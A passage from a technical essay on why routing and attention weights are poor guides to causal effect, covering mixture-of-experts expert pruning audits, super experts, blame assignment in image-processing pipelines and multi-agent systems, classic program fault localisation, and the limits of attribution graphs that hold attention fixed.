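In the feed-forward parts, the embedding had less than half the weight of the current state but five times the effect. If the effects are measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, masking the embedding there reduced the correct answer's typical probability by a factor of about 590, compared with 3.5 for the current state. The latest completed block had a weight of nearly 0.1 in both parts but no detectable effect in either.

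A control model showed that routing weights can look informative without depending on the input at all. Javadov took an ordinary transformer of the same size, which had learned with fixed additions, and loaded it into the software for Block Attention Residuals. The software then generated weights from a fixed schedule. When there were $S$ sources to choose from, the current state received

$$\frac{e^{3}}{S - 1 + e^{3}}$$

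and the other sources shared the rest equally. The current state's weight therefore fell from 0.953 with two sources to 0.742 with eight, and its average was 0.840 whatever the prompt contained. Someone who saw only the average weights might conclude that this model had learned to concentrate on its current state.

Masking the current state harmed the control model, and masking anything else made almost no difference. In that sense, the weights indicated the right source. But the average weight on the current state was exactly the same in the attention and feed-forward parts, while the harm from masking that state was 2.64 in the attention part and 8.82 in the feed-forward part, more than three times as large.

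The comparison is limited because the weights are averages over all layers, taken at the last token of prompts that the model answered correctly. The embedding's large effect came entirely from the first third of the layers, which have few earlier states to draw on, so its weight there may well have been larger than its average of 0.228. A layer-by-layer comparison might show closer agreement between weights and effects. But the average, which is the summary people are most likely to read, would probably still be a poor measure of effect.

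Javadov also notes that masking a source tests whether the model relies on that route, not whether the source contains useful information. If another route can supply the same information, masking the first will have no effect. The results come from one trained model and one control on an artificial task, so the pattern may not generalise.

### An audit of expert statistics

Mixture-of-experts models provide a larger test, because engineers already use routing statistics to make decisions about them. These models need a lot of memory to hold their experts, though each token uses only a few of them. Expert pruning reduces memory use by deleting some experts. The usual method is to run the model on sample text, score every expert and delete the lowest-scoring ones.

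*What We Keep of What We Forget* (Ali, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) surveys rules for scoring experts. Some count how often the router selects each expert. Others use the size of the expert's output, sometimes multiplied by the routing weight. One multiplies the frequency of selection by how much the output varies.

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, asked whether such scores predict what happens when an expert is missing at a particular token, citing Jain and Wallace's result as a precedent. They tested four statistics: how often the router selects an expert, the expert's average routing weight when selected, the typical size of its activations and how much those activations vary. They measured each at five layers of OLMoE-1B-7B, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model.

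For each combination, they sampled 200 token positions in Wikipedia text. At each position, they removed the highest-scoring expert that the router had selected and recorded the increase in the model's loss on the next token. They then did the same for the lowest-scoring selected expert. If the statistic is a valid guide, removing the high-scoring expert should usually increase the loss more.

The researchers reported the results as Cohen's $d$, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. All 60 values were below 0.23. If the differences followed a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.23 would mean that the higher-scoring expert mattered more at about 59% of positions, compared with 50% by chance. No statistic was significant at any layer once they had corrected for testing so many combinations and required two statistical tests to agree.

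Of the 60 values in Engmann and colleagues' tables, 44 are positive, although they describe the signs of the effects as inconsistent. Activation size has a positive value in 14 of 15 cases, with an average of about 0.06, while average routing weight has one in only 8 of 15. The cases aren't independent, so these counts are not a significance test, but they suggest that the size of an expert's output is slightly informative about its effect and that its average routing weight is almost uninformative. Neither relationship is strong enough to support a claim about one token.

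An average routing weight may be a poor guide to an expert's effect at a given token simply because it doesn't reflect that token. The test was therefore repeated using each expert's actual weight at the token. At OLMoE's last layer, the result was $d = 0.231$ (95% interval 0.09 to 0.37). Neither of the other two models had a comparable result.

Engmann and colleagues argue that this positive result shows their method could have detected an effect of the other statistics if there had been one. This evidence is weaker than it looks. One of the 60 original results, for variation in activations at Qwen's last layer, was $d = 0.222$, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.36. They classified it as noise because it did not meet the corrected threshold on the second test. The OLMoE result also fails the second test at its own corrected threshold, with a p-value of 0.019 against a limit of 0.01. The two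 results are almost the same size, so they should probably either both count as effects or both count as noise.

They acknowledge that the intervals are wide, about 0.14 either side of each estimate, so they claim only that no statistic had a reliably positive effect. Small real effects are still possible. All three models are also highly redundant, running between 6.7% and 12.5% of their experts for each token. Routing statistics might work better in models with fewer experts, such as Mixtral, because each expert does more of the computation.

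A further analysis suggests that in Qwen1.5-MoE, the link between an expert's routing weight and its effect weakens mostly between the layer's output and the model's final scores for possible next tokens. Removing experts with higher routing weights tended to change the layer's output more, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.74 depending on the layer. The size of that change was a much weaker guide to how much the expert affected the final scores, with correlations of 0.08 at the first layer and between 0.28 and 0.39 at the others tested.

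### Why pruning can still work

Pruning by these statistics has often worked, even though they do little to identify important experts. A second experiment by Engmann and colleagues suggests a possible reason. If removing almost any choice of experts does little harm, even a poor scoring rule may look good. OLMoE's router selects eight experts for each token. At six of the model's layers, the researchers removed the selected experts one after another, starting with the one that had the highest weight. Five of those layers were among the first ten, and removing seven of the eight experts at any one of these five raised the average loss by at most 0.083 nats, equivalent to a fall of about 8% in the typical probability of the correct next token.

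Removing seven experts had a larger effect in the last layer, where it raised the average loss by 0.431 nats, equivalent to a fall of about 35% in the probability of the correct continuation. This average is misleading because the median increase was below 0.02 nats, while the loss for the worst-affected 5% of tokens rose by at least 2.63 nats, cutting the probability of the correct continuation to about a fourteenth of its original value or less. The first layer shows a milder version of the same pattern, with a median increase of zero and an increase of at least 0.433 nats for the worst-affected 5%.

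People compressing a model can reasonably care most about the average, but an expert that is dispensable on average may have been decisive in a bad case, which is where an investigation of a wrong answer usually starts. Deployed pruning also differs from the audit because engineers delete experts for every token at once and often retrain the model afterwards. The researchers say their results show that pruning's success need not come from identifying the experts that matter to particular tokens, not that pruning fails.

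How well pruning works also depends on what one measures. Ali and colleagues replaced a quarter of the experts in three models, each with its average output. The models kept 92–97% of their accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but only 5–65% of their scores on school mathematics problems and at most 17% on programming. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) found a similar contrast in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Deleting most of the experts in the last two layers had little effect on how well the model predicted the text of a prompt, but the same experts were very important once it began to generate an answer.

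Some newer methods score experts by their effects instead. *Awakening Dormant Experts* (2026) removes each expert in turn and measures the increase in loss, partly because an expert with a low routing weight can still be critical. *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning* (2026) simulates the removal of an expert, lets the router choose a replacement, and measures how much the layer's output changes. It also gives an approximation that needs less compute and ranks experts in nearly the same order, which makes it practical to estimate the change in a layer's output for every expert. However, the Qwen correlations suggest that this change is only a moderate guide to the model's final answer.

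### Single experts that matter a great deal

Despite the audit's results, other experiments have found large effects from single experts or small groups of them. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) separated the effect of an expert's identity from the effect of its weight. In the middle layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, they forced the router to include the experts it most often selects for tokens about religion. Giving these experts a weight close to that of a naturally top-ranked expert raised the probability of religious words to about 3.5 times its normal level. Randomly chosen experts with the same assigned weight did not raise it.

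For a given expert, the weight did matter. The religion experts had no detectable effect at a weight of one eighth, which is an equal share among eight experts, but their effect grew at higher weights. This fits the formula for a layer's output, in which the weight scales the vector the expert supplies. Because different experts supply different vectors, we can learn little about their relative effects by comparing their weights.

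Forcing a model to use an expert shows what the expert can do, which may differ from what it does when the router selects it normally. Athmaram and colleagues also removed one naturally selected expert at a time and compared the effect with that of removing a similar expert unrelated to the topic. They found no reliable difference and describe the test as inconclusive because the remaining experts may have compensated.

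Knockouts had clearer effects in much smaller models. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, studied models with 76–84 million parameters and 1,024 very simple experts in each layer. Each expert responds to one direction in the token's vector and writes along one direction in the output. For the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", removing the highest-weighted expert in one layer reduced the probability that the next word was "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. The KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without that expert was 0.468, where zero means no change, and this was the largest value from any of these knockouts.

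They also blocked experts they had identified with particular topics. Blocking the time-word expert reduced the probability of time words by 34%, and blocking the place-name expert reduced the probability of place names by 23%. Blocking the experts for number words and for connectives such as "moreover" had almost no effect on those words, because the router rarely selected these experts on the test prompts.

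Blocking a random expert had no effect either, but this is a weak comparison because the router selects only a few of a layer's 1,024 experts for each token, so a random one would seldom have been running. The knockouts also did not compare high-weighted experts with low-weighted ones on the same token, as the audit did. They show that one expert can matter a lot in a small model with simple experts, but not that we could have learned this from its routing weight.

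The largest effects come from what Su, Li and colleagues (2025) call super experts in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*. Disabling three super experts, out of 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.70 to 59.86 and cut its score on competition mathematics from 80% to zero. The model often repeated itself until it reached the maximum length. Disabling three random experts left perplexity at 8.71, and choosing them from the same layers as the super experts made no difference.

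Su and colleagues found these super experts by looking for extremely large values in their outputs. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they sit in three consecutive early layers and act mainly on the first token, building up a few extremely large values in its vector. That token then becomes an attention sink for later heads. Removing the super experts reduced attention to the first token by around 90% in most layers. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from losing the attention sink, which someone looking only at an attention map might have dismissed as wasted weight.

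The router gives super experts very high scores on the first token, so a full routing record would contain a clue to their importance. Averaging the scores over a whole text can hide this clue, because the first token is only one of thousands. This is presumably why pruning experts by how often the router selects them fails on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a failure that Ali and colleagues trace to a single super expert.

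DeepSeek-V2-Lite was also one of the three models in the audit, which reported no comparable effect. The model's two super experts are in layers 3 and 4, but the audit tested layers 1, 7, 13, 20 and 26. Testing layers 3 and 4 might not have revealed the effect either, because the audit removed an expert at one token and measured the loss only on the prediction at that same token. Removing a super expert does most of its damage through the first token's influence on all later tokens, which this measurement would have missed.

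## How routes not taken misplace blame in pipelines of models

A trace lists the components that ran, but a failure can occur because a component didn't run. If the detector in a camera system misses a speed sign, it never calls the classifier that reads speed limits, so the classifier doesn't appear in the trace. Someone who compares this trace with one from a successful run will see that the classifier is missing and may well blame it, although the detector is at fault.

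The railway system that Chowdhury and D'Souza study can fail in this way because each of its five classifiers is control-dependent on the detector. When it does, their method, SETA, can misplace the blame.

### How SETA scores a module

Engineers rarely have the correct output for every module and every image, so SETA uses metamorphic relations, which are rules about how a module's output may change when its input changes in a way that shouldn't matter. For example, fog doesn't change the number on a speed sign, so the classifier should give the same label with and without fog. Engineers can check this without knowing the correct label. But a classifier that gives the same wrong label both times satisfies the relation, while one that misreads the sign only in clear weather violates it.

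Chowdhury and D'Souza take images filmed from the front of a train and corrupt them with software that offers 15 effects, such as snow, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. They run the whole system on the original image and again on the corrupted one, record a tree of module calls for each run, and match up the corresponding nodes. Each classifier has to satisfy one relation, which is that its label stays the same. The detector has to satisfy four:

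- The objects it finds in the corrupted image are a subset of those it found in the original.
- Each box that persists overlaps the original box by more than 0.9, measured as the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together.
- The persisting objects keep their labels.
- The classifiers it calls are a subset of those it called before.

The score $S_i$ is 1 if module $i$ satisfies all its relations and 0 if it violates any of them. The system's score $S$ is the product of the module scores, and the system counts as having failed when $S = 0$. A module's failure contribution is then

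$$FC_i = \frac{\text{failed test cases in which } S_i = 0}{\text{failed test cases}}$$

and its share of the blame is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{FC_i}{\sum_j FC_j}$$

The published pseudocode, Algorithm 1, extends this definition. For each failed test case, it adds 1 to a module's count if the module violated a relation and another 1 if the module ran on only one of the two images, so a single failure can count twice against the same module.

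### A failure score with no separate failure

Debugging usually starts from an outcome that someone cares about, such as a vehicle travelling at the wrong speed. In SETA, the system fails whenever at least one module violates its own relation, so a box that moves slightly too far counts as a system failure even if the classifier still reads the sign and the vehicle behaves correctly.

This also makes the restriction to failed test cases redundant. Every violation is a system failure by definition, so the failed cases in which a module violated its relations are simply all the cases in which it did. If we leave aside the extra count in Algorithm 1 and write $V_i$ for the number of cases in which module $i$ violated a relation, the denominators cancel and

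$$\alpha_i = \frac{V_i}{\sum_j V_j}$$

Suppose the detector has 30 violations and a classifier has 10, so their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. The shares would be the same whether all or none of the classifier's violations followed a bad box from the detector. The score therefore cannot show whether errors spread from one module to the next, which is what Chowdhury and D'Souza want to find out.

They acknowledge that blaming the first module to violate a relation can be misleading, because an incomplete set of relations may have missed a subtle error further upstream. They hope that statistics over many cases will reduce this problem, but those statistics come from the same relations. A box 100 pixels wide can shift 5 pixels sideways and still have an overlap of 95/105, or about 0.905. If that shift cuts off part of a digit, the classifier violates its relation and the detector doesn't. Testing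 a million images would only produce more cases in which the classifier is blamed for the detector's error.

### The published results

The main results table gives scores for three modules under ten kinds of corruption. Four columns are enough to show a difficulty in interpreting it. The totals are not in the original table.

| Module | Impulse noise | Snow | Fog | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
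| Detector | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Speed-sign classifier | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Main-signal classifier | 0.013 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.103 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 1.05 |

Chowdhury and D'Souza label these figures $\alpha_i$, but shares of blame should add up to 1 for each kind of corruption. Elsewhere they describe the table as showing each model's erroneous predictions, so the figures may be error rates. If so, the detector appears to make the fewest errors with impulse noise. But if they are shares of blame and we rescale each column to add up to 1, the detector's share is largest for impulse noise, at 0.68, compared with 0.53 for fog.

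A second experiment used three image classifiers that vote on the same picture. SETA estimated each one's accuracy from how often its answers changed under corruption, and the estimates were between 1.3 and 1.9 percentage points too high. Chowdhury and D'Souza used the estimates to identify a custom network as the worst of the three, but the least accurate was actually VGG16, a standard network, at 79.84% against the custom network's 80.00%. That gap is tiny, so the mistake matters little. However, the experiment can't test whether SETA traces errors through a pipeline, because the classifiers don't call one another.

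The last experiment measured how stable a text-reading system was on seven images. On average, 61% of the corrupted versions produced text within two single-character edits of the original. The experiment treated the system as one module, so there was no blame to divide between modules. None of the experiments planted a known fault in the pipeline and checked whether SETA found it.

### A missed speed sign

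Here is a hypothetical case in which the fault is known. The numbers are worked out by hand from Algorithm 1 and do not come from the experiments.

Forty images each show a speed sign that the system reads correctly in clear weather. When fog is added, the detector misses the sign in all 40. The classifier would have read every foggy sign correctly, but the system never calls it.

The detector passes all four of its relations because it finds nothing in the fog. The empty set is a subset of every set, there are no persisting boxes or labels to compare, and the set of classifiers it calls is also empty. The relations presumably allow missing objects because thick fog does hide some things, but as a result they can't catch a detector that misses a visible sign.

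The classifier's relation compares two labels, and here there is only one. Chowdhury and D'Souza do not say what score an absent module gets. They write that a module that was expected but not triggered is recorded as a component-level fault, but they do not say which component is at fault. The table gives the result for both ways of scoring the absent classifier, with the published relations and with an extra relation that flags missed objects.

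| Detector's relations | Absent classifier | Failures recorded | Detector's share | Classifier's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | Counts as a violation | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| As published | Not scored | 0 | Undefined | Undefined |
| Misses flagged | Counts as a violation | 40 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Misses flagged | Not scored | 40 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the first row, the algorithm assigns all the blame to the classifier, although the fault lies elsewhere. In the second, no module has violated a relation, so the algorithm records no failure and never reaches the line that compares which modules ran. The results omit all 40 missed signs.

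Chowdhury and D'Souza describe a relation that would flag the misses, called a phantom call invariant, which requires the set of called modules to stay exactly the same. The detector's published relations use the weaker subset version. With the stronger version, the detector gets 1 for its violation in each run. The classifier gets 1 for having run on only one image, plus another 1 if its absence counts as a violation, so it is still assigned at least half the blame.

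If we used the definition of $FC_i$ without the extra count and left absent modules unscored, the detector would get all the blame once misses were flagged. That happens to be right here, but it would be wrong if the classifier also couldn't read signs in fog, and the traces would be the same in both cases.

### Supplying the missing box

We can tell the two cases apart with an intervention. We take the box the detector drew on the clear image, use it as the detector's output on the foggy image, and run the classifier. The software adds fog without moving anything, so the box is still in the right place.

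If the classifier now reads the sign correctly, restoring the detection was enough. If it misreads the sign, repairing the detector alone would not have helped, and we have found a second fault that the trace did not show. In the example, supplying the box corrects all 40 runs. Replacing only the classifier with a perfect one corrects none of them, because the system still wouldn't call the classifier.

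Real fog makes this harder because there may be no clear image of the same scene. Someone would have to draw the missing box, and an unusually good box might help the classifier more than any realistic repair to the detector would.

Chowdhury and D'Souza also write that the corrupted runs take place "under identical routing conditions". Taken literally, this would mean calling the classifier in the fog even if the detector found no sign. But they don't specify what box the classifier would then receive, and Algorithm 1's check of which modules ran would be unnecessary if the same modules always ran.

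### Omitted code in ordinary programs

Programmers had this problem long before anyone built pipelines of neural networks. In 2007, Zhang, Tallam and colleagues, in *Towards Locating Execution Omission Errors*, studied faults that cause a program to skip code it should have run. One of their examples comes from gzip, a file compression program. In simplified form, the code is:

```
1  save_name = no_name              (should be: not no_name)
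2  flags = 0
3  if (save_name) flags = ORIG_NAME
4  output flags
```

The user wants the compressed file to keep its original name, so `no_name` is false. Line 1 wrongly sets `save_name` to false as well, so the program skips the assignment on line 3 and line 4 outputs 0.

A common debugging method, dynamic slicing, starts from the wrong output and works backwards through the data and control dependences of the code that ran. The 0 came from line 2, so the slice contains lines 2 and 4 but leaves out line 1, which contains the mistake. The branch on line 3 affected the output by leaving `flags` unchanged, but dynamic slicing only follows what happened, so it finds no link from the output to the branch.

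Relevant slicing adds the missing link by analysing the program's text. It counts a branch as a possible influence on a value if the value might have changed had the branch gone the other way. The slice then includes line 3, and through it line 1. It also includes many branches that couldn't have made a difference, because the analysis keeps every branch it cannot rule out.

Zhang and colleagues tested these methods on nine faults in four Unix programs. They had selected faults that ordinary slicing missed, so ordinary slices contained none of the nine. Relevant slices contained all nine but could be very large. For one fault in the text editor sed, the relevant slice had 575 distinct statements, which together had run about 392,000 times.

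Their solution, called predicate switching, is to run the program again on the same input, force one branch to go the other way, and check whether the suspect value changes. Forcing the branch at line 3 changes `flags` and produces the correct output, so that branch mattered. Forcing an unrelated branch later in gzip leaves the output unchanged, so they can ignore that one. In an earlier paper, *Locating Faults Through Automated Predicate Switching*, Zhang, Gupta and Gupta forced branches in the same way to look for a single switch that would make the whole run succeed.

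A forced branch can change much of what the program does next, so it isn't always obvious which step of the new run corresponds to the suspect step in the old one. Zhang and colleagues group each branch with the steps that depend on it and match these groups between runs. If the new run skipped the suspect step, they count that as an effect of the branch.

Switching every branch would take too long, so the researchers first remove steps that evidently produced correct values, then test only branches that might affect what is left. This method found all nine faults. It took between 1 and 313 forced runs, with a median of 5, and the final gzip slice had 5 statements, compared with 48 from relevant slicing. However, a programmer has to confirm when an intermediate value is correct. In the experiment, the researchers did this up to 15 times per fault, and they had already worked out how each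 fault led to the failure.

Forcing a branch can also produce a run that the program could never produce without intervention. For example, the run might execute both the code for values above 10 and the code for values below 5 on the same value. Zhang and colleagues reply that one of the conditions might be the fault, so a path that is impossible in the faulty program may be possible in the correct one. They also admit that the method can miss a dependence when one branch is nested inside another, because the inner branch may not run even when the outer one is forced.

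Both problems can occur in a pipeline. If the railway system ignored detections with low confidence, restoring a box with a low score would still not make the classifier run. Restoring a missing detection also requires the engineer to choose its position, size and confidence, and the result may depend on those values. Switching a simple branch doesn't involve this choice, because the branch has only two outcomes.

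### Confounding in statistical fault localisation

Rerunning a program many times can be expensive, so many methods look for patterns in test results instead. In spectrum-based fault localisation, engineers run a set of tests, record which parts of the program each test used, and give high scores to parts that appear mostly in failed tests. One popular score, Ochiai, is

$$\frac{n_{cf}}{\sqrt{(n_{cf} + n_{uf})(n_{cf} + n_{cs})}}$$

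where $n_{cf}$ is the number of failed runs that used the component, $n_{uf}$ is the number of failed runs that didn't, and $n_{cs}$ is the number of successful runs that did.

Suppose we give the railway system a fallback module that keeps the previous speed limit whenever the detector finds no sign. In 60 of 100 foggy runs, the detector finds the sign and the classifier reads it correctly. In the other 40, the detector misses the sign and the fallback keeps an outdated limit.

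| Component | Failed runs that used it | Successful runs that used it | Ochiai score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 40 of 40 | 60 of 60 | 0.63 |
| Speed-sign classifier | 0 of 40 | 60 of 60 | 0 |
| Fallback | 40 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 1 |

The fallback gets the highest possible score for working as its designers intended. The classifier gets zero, which is fair if it can read the 40 missed signs, but it would also get zero if it couldn't read any.

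The fallback's score is confounded because the detector's miss causes both the fallback to run and the failure, so the fallback and the failure occur together. Küçük, Henderson and Podgurski (2021), in *Improving Fault Localization by Integrating Value and Predicate Based Causal Inference Techniques*, found the same problem with a real bug in Google's Closure Compiler. A condition used "less than" instead of "less than or equal to", and two of 6,050 tests failed. Under Ochiai, the faulty condition tied with 23 other items and ranked 17th.

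Küçük and colleagues' method uses machine learning to predict whether a run would have failed if a variable had taken a different value, while adjusting for the variables that influenced it. This raised the faulty condition to fifth place overall and first among the conditions. To check that the adjustment was responsible, they left the faulty condition out of it when scoring a correct loop that depended on that condition. The loop rose from 18th to 14th, overtaking the real fault, which fell to 16th. Two failed tests are weak evidence, but they also report that their method did substantially better than competing methods on about 800 program versions with real faults.

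The idea of adjusting for confounding in this setting goes back at least to Baah, Podgurski and Harrold (2010), in *Causal inference for statistical fault localization*. They used a program's dependence graph to decide what to adjust for. As Küçük and colleagues describe it, the model is a linear regression that we can write as

$$Y = a + \tau T + bC + \varepsilon$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the test failed, $T$ is 1 if the statement ran, and $C$ is 1 if the branching point that controls the statement ran. The coefficient $\tau$ estimates the effect of running the statement. Two years later, Baah, in *Statistical causal analysis for fault localization*, concluded that existing statistical techniques find the parts of a program most associated with failure, not the causes of failure. Their scores can still help an engineer decide what to test.

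This regression wouldn't clear the fallback of blame. The detector runs every time, so $C$ is always 1 and adjusting for it changes nothing. The detector's decision does vary, but the fallback runs exactly when the detector finds no sign, so no run has one without the other and we can't separate their effects. Someone has to create such a run, for example by switching off the fallback after a miss or supplying the missing box.

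### Spectrum analysis of multi-agent systems

Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, apply spectrum analysis to systems of several agents working on a task together. Their method, FAMAS, reruns a failed task 20 times from the start. The agents don't behave identically each time, so some runs may succeed. A language model then converts the logs into a list of actions, grouping those that mean the same thing, and a formula scores each action in the original failed run. FAMAS doesn't deliberately change anything in the reruns, so they provide more observations but no interventions.

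In one example, an agent must answer a question about the volume of a bag of fish in a student paper. It searches the web with a poor query, gets the wrong results, and later tries another poor query. Searches like these often appear in failed runs, and successful runs tend to use a better query.

The method's formula can be written as

$$\text{score} = r \times K \times (1 + \beta) \times (1 + \gamma)$$

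$K$ measures association with failure. It is the average of two fractions: the share of failed runs that contain the action, and the share of runs containing the action that failed. An action repeated within a run counts for slightly less in these totals. $\beta$ is the action's share of everything its agent does, and $\gamma$ is the share of the agent's runs in which the action appears. The remaining factor, $r$, rewards repetition within the original failed run. If the action occurs $f$ times there,

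$$r = 1 + \log_{1/\lambda} f$$

with $\lambda$ set to 0.9. This makes $r$ equal to 1 for an action that occurs once and about 7.6 for an action that occurs twice.

This rewards repetition very heavily. Suppose half the runs fail, and a planning step occurs twice in every run. Its $K$ is 0.75, so the first two factors give it about 5.7. A bad search that occurs once in every failed run, and never in a successful one, has the highest possible $K$ of 1, but the same factors give it only 1. The other two factors can multiply a score by at most 4, so the planning step will always rank higher.

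The formula nevertheless did fairly well on Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs in which people have marked the responsible agent and action. Ge and colleagues report that it identified the agent in 57.6% of cases and the action in 29.4%, compared with 23.7% and 14.4% for random guessing. The full formula identified the action in 54 runs, while the basic association score did so in 39. Repetition may therefore be a useful clue in these runs, perhaps because agents often retry a step that has gone wrong. But an agent may also repeat a good step because an earlier agent keeps giving it bad information.

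The results also depend on having some successful runs to compare. If all 21 runs fail, every action in them has the maximum value for the second fraction in $K$. Only the first fraction then distinguishes actions, and it is highest for whatever the agents do every time, so $K$ measures how routine an action is. Tarantula, another standard score, is undefined when there are no successful runs, and the version of the method that used it identified the action in only 2.2% of cases.

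Missing actions are a problem here too. Suppose the agents succeed when one of them checks a source and fail when none of them does. The check never appears in a failed run, so its $K$ and its score are both zero. The method can only blame actions the agents took in the failed run, such as writing the final answer. It might identify the decision to skip the check, but only if that decision appears in the log and the language model lists it as an action. To test whether the check would have made the difference, an engineer has to add it to the failed run and let the agents continue from there.

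## Attribution that holds the recorded routing fixed

Researchers who study a network's internals often try to explain an output from one recorded run, without running the network again. They hold the recorded routing fixed and divide credit for the output among everything that routing carried. The calculation is exact and takes little compute, but it gives no credit to a token that affected the output only by changing the routing.

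### One attention head

An attention head computes a query vector from the current position and a key vector from every position it can attend to. The match between the query and the key at position $s$ gives a score $S_s$, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. The head's output is

$$o = \sum_s \alpha_s v_s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{e^{S_s}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

Let $u$ be the direction in which the output favours one answer over another, so that the outcome is $u \cdot o$. If we hold the weights $\alpha_s$ at their recorded values, the outcome is exactly the sum of the terms $\alpha_s (u \cdot v_s)$, one for each position. Each term is that position's credit. The value $v_s$ is linear in the vector at position $s$, so we can divide each credit among the earlier components that contributed to that vector. This calculation does not include the queries and keys that determined the weights.

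Suppose a model reads "red blue first" and has to name the first colour. For simplicity, the values are single numbers: 1 for "red", −1 for "blue" and 0 for "first". A positive output means the answer "red". The query comes from "first". It gives "red" a score of 2.08 (the natural logarithm of 8) and each of the other two words a score of 0. The weights are 0.8 for "red" and 0.1 for each of the other two, so the output is 0.7. The credits are 0.8 for "red", −0.1 for "blue" and 0 for "first".

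But if the last word were "second", the scores of the two colours would swap and the answer would be "blue". After a change, we can either let the head recompute its weights or keep the recorded ones. The table compares the outputs in these two cases.

| Change | Output with new weights | Output with recorded weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| "first" becomes "second" | −0.7 | 0.7 |
| Vector for "first" set to zero | 0 | 0.7 |
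| Vector for "red" set to zero | −0.33 | −0.1 |

The last column matches the credits. Removing "red" lowers the output by 0.8, and removing "first" does not change it. An experimenter who kept the weights fixed while intervening would therefore confirm that "first" had no effect.

Attribution gives "first" some credit if the attention weights can change. A small increase in the score of position $s$ changes the output by $\alpha_s (v_s - o)$ per unit, which is 0.24 for "red". Removing "first" lowers the score of "red" by 2.08, so the gradient predicts that the output will fall by 0.50. The output actually falls by 0.7, so this estimate is too low, but it is much closer than the estimate of zero from holding the weights fixed.

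### Anthropic's attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied the same idea to whole language models in *Circuit Tracing*. Their attribution graphs each describe how a model produced one token on one prompt.

A transformer's feed-forward layers (MLPs) are also nonlinear, so the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the MLPs' outputs using a small number of active features that people can often label. In an 18-layer test model, using the largest transcoder in place of the MLPs gave the same most likely next token as the original model on only about half of the test prompts, so the researchers added error terms for each prompt they studied to make up the difference. They also held fixed the attention weights and the denominators that normalisation layers use to rescale each vector.

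The result reproduces every activation on that prompt exactly, and its features interact linearly. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up the direct linear paths between them. The edges into a feature add up to its input. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already used transcoders to build a graph that is strictly linear for a given input, leaving the interpretation of attention patterns to a separate step.

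In one of Anthropic's examples, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but "National" has minimal influence. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that "National" contributes mainly through attention patterns, which their method doesn't explain. If so, "National" plays the same role in a real model as "first" does in the colour example. They write that the graphs account for the information that moves between positions, "but not why the model moved that information".

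Interventions support many of the edges in the graphs. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 had separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the features for the final 6 changed the model's answer from 95 to 98, leaving the tens digit the same. But the researchers kept the attention weights fixed in their perturbation experiments too. Like the last column of the table, these experiments can confirm an edge in the graph but can't reveal an effect that works by changing the attention weights.

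They also scored the influence of one feature on another by combining all the paths between them. Across pairs of features, this score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect that ablating the first feature had on the second, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The score is accurate enough to help choose experiments, but it doesn't subtract negative paths from positive ones, so a feature whose paths cancel can still appear influential.

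A broader test applied the same perturbations to the linear version and the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The effects differed most in size, which Ameisen and colleagues suspect is due to the fixed normalisation denominators. A graph that matches a run exactly can therefore still be unreliable for predicting the effects of a perturbation.

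### Attributing the attention pattern

A few months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, acknowledged that the missing information made the graphs "useless" for many prompts. One prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with three options and 1945 as option B. The original graph had an edge from the letter B in the prompt to the answer B. If the model had wrongly chosen A, the graph would presumably have had an edge from the letter A, and an engineer would have learned almost nothing from it about the mistake.

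Their extension divides the attention scores among features. A score is linear in the vector at the query position and, separately, in the vector at the key position. If a sparse autoencoder writes both vectors as sums of features, the score becomes

$$S = \sum_{f,g} a_f\, b_g\, \big(d_f^\top W_{QK}\, d_g\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $a_f$ and $b_g$ are the activations of features at the query and key positions, $d_f$ and $d_g$ are their directions, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights. Each term attributes part of the score to a pair of features. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph, so they know which scores are worth explaining.

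The method helped when researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow. The model answers "Yes", or "No" if the question says red. In both cases, the important inputs came from fairly similar features on the word "banana", but different heads carried them. One group of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another group does so when it doesn't. When the researchers replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the query inputs to these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The colour affected the answer by changing which heads attended to "banana", much as "first" changed which colour the head attended to.

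Another experiment used a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". Weakening a feature for the names of aunts and uncles in the key inputs of selected heads stopped the model from predicting "Sally". The researchers had to change roughly 3–10% of all heads to do this, but fewer than half as many if they froze the attention patterns of the other heads. They think other heads normally compensate by attending to "Sally" instead. Freezing attention can therefore exaggerate an effect as well as hide one.

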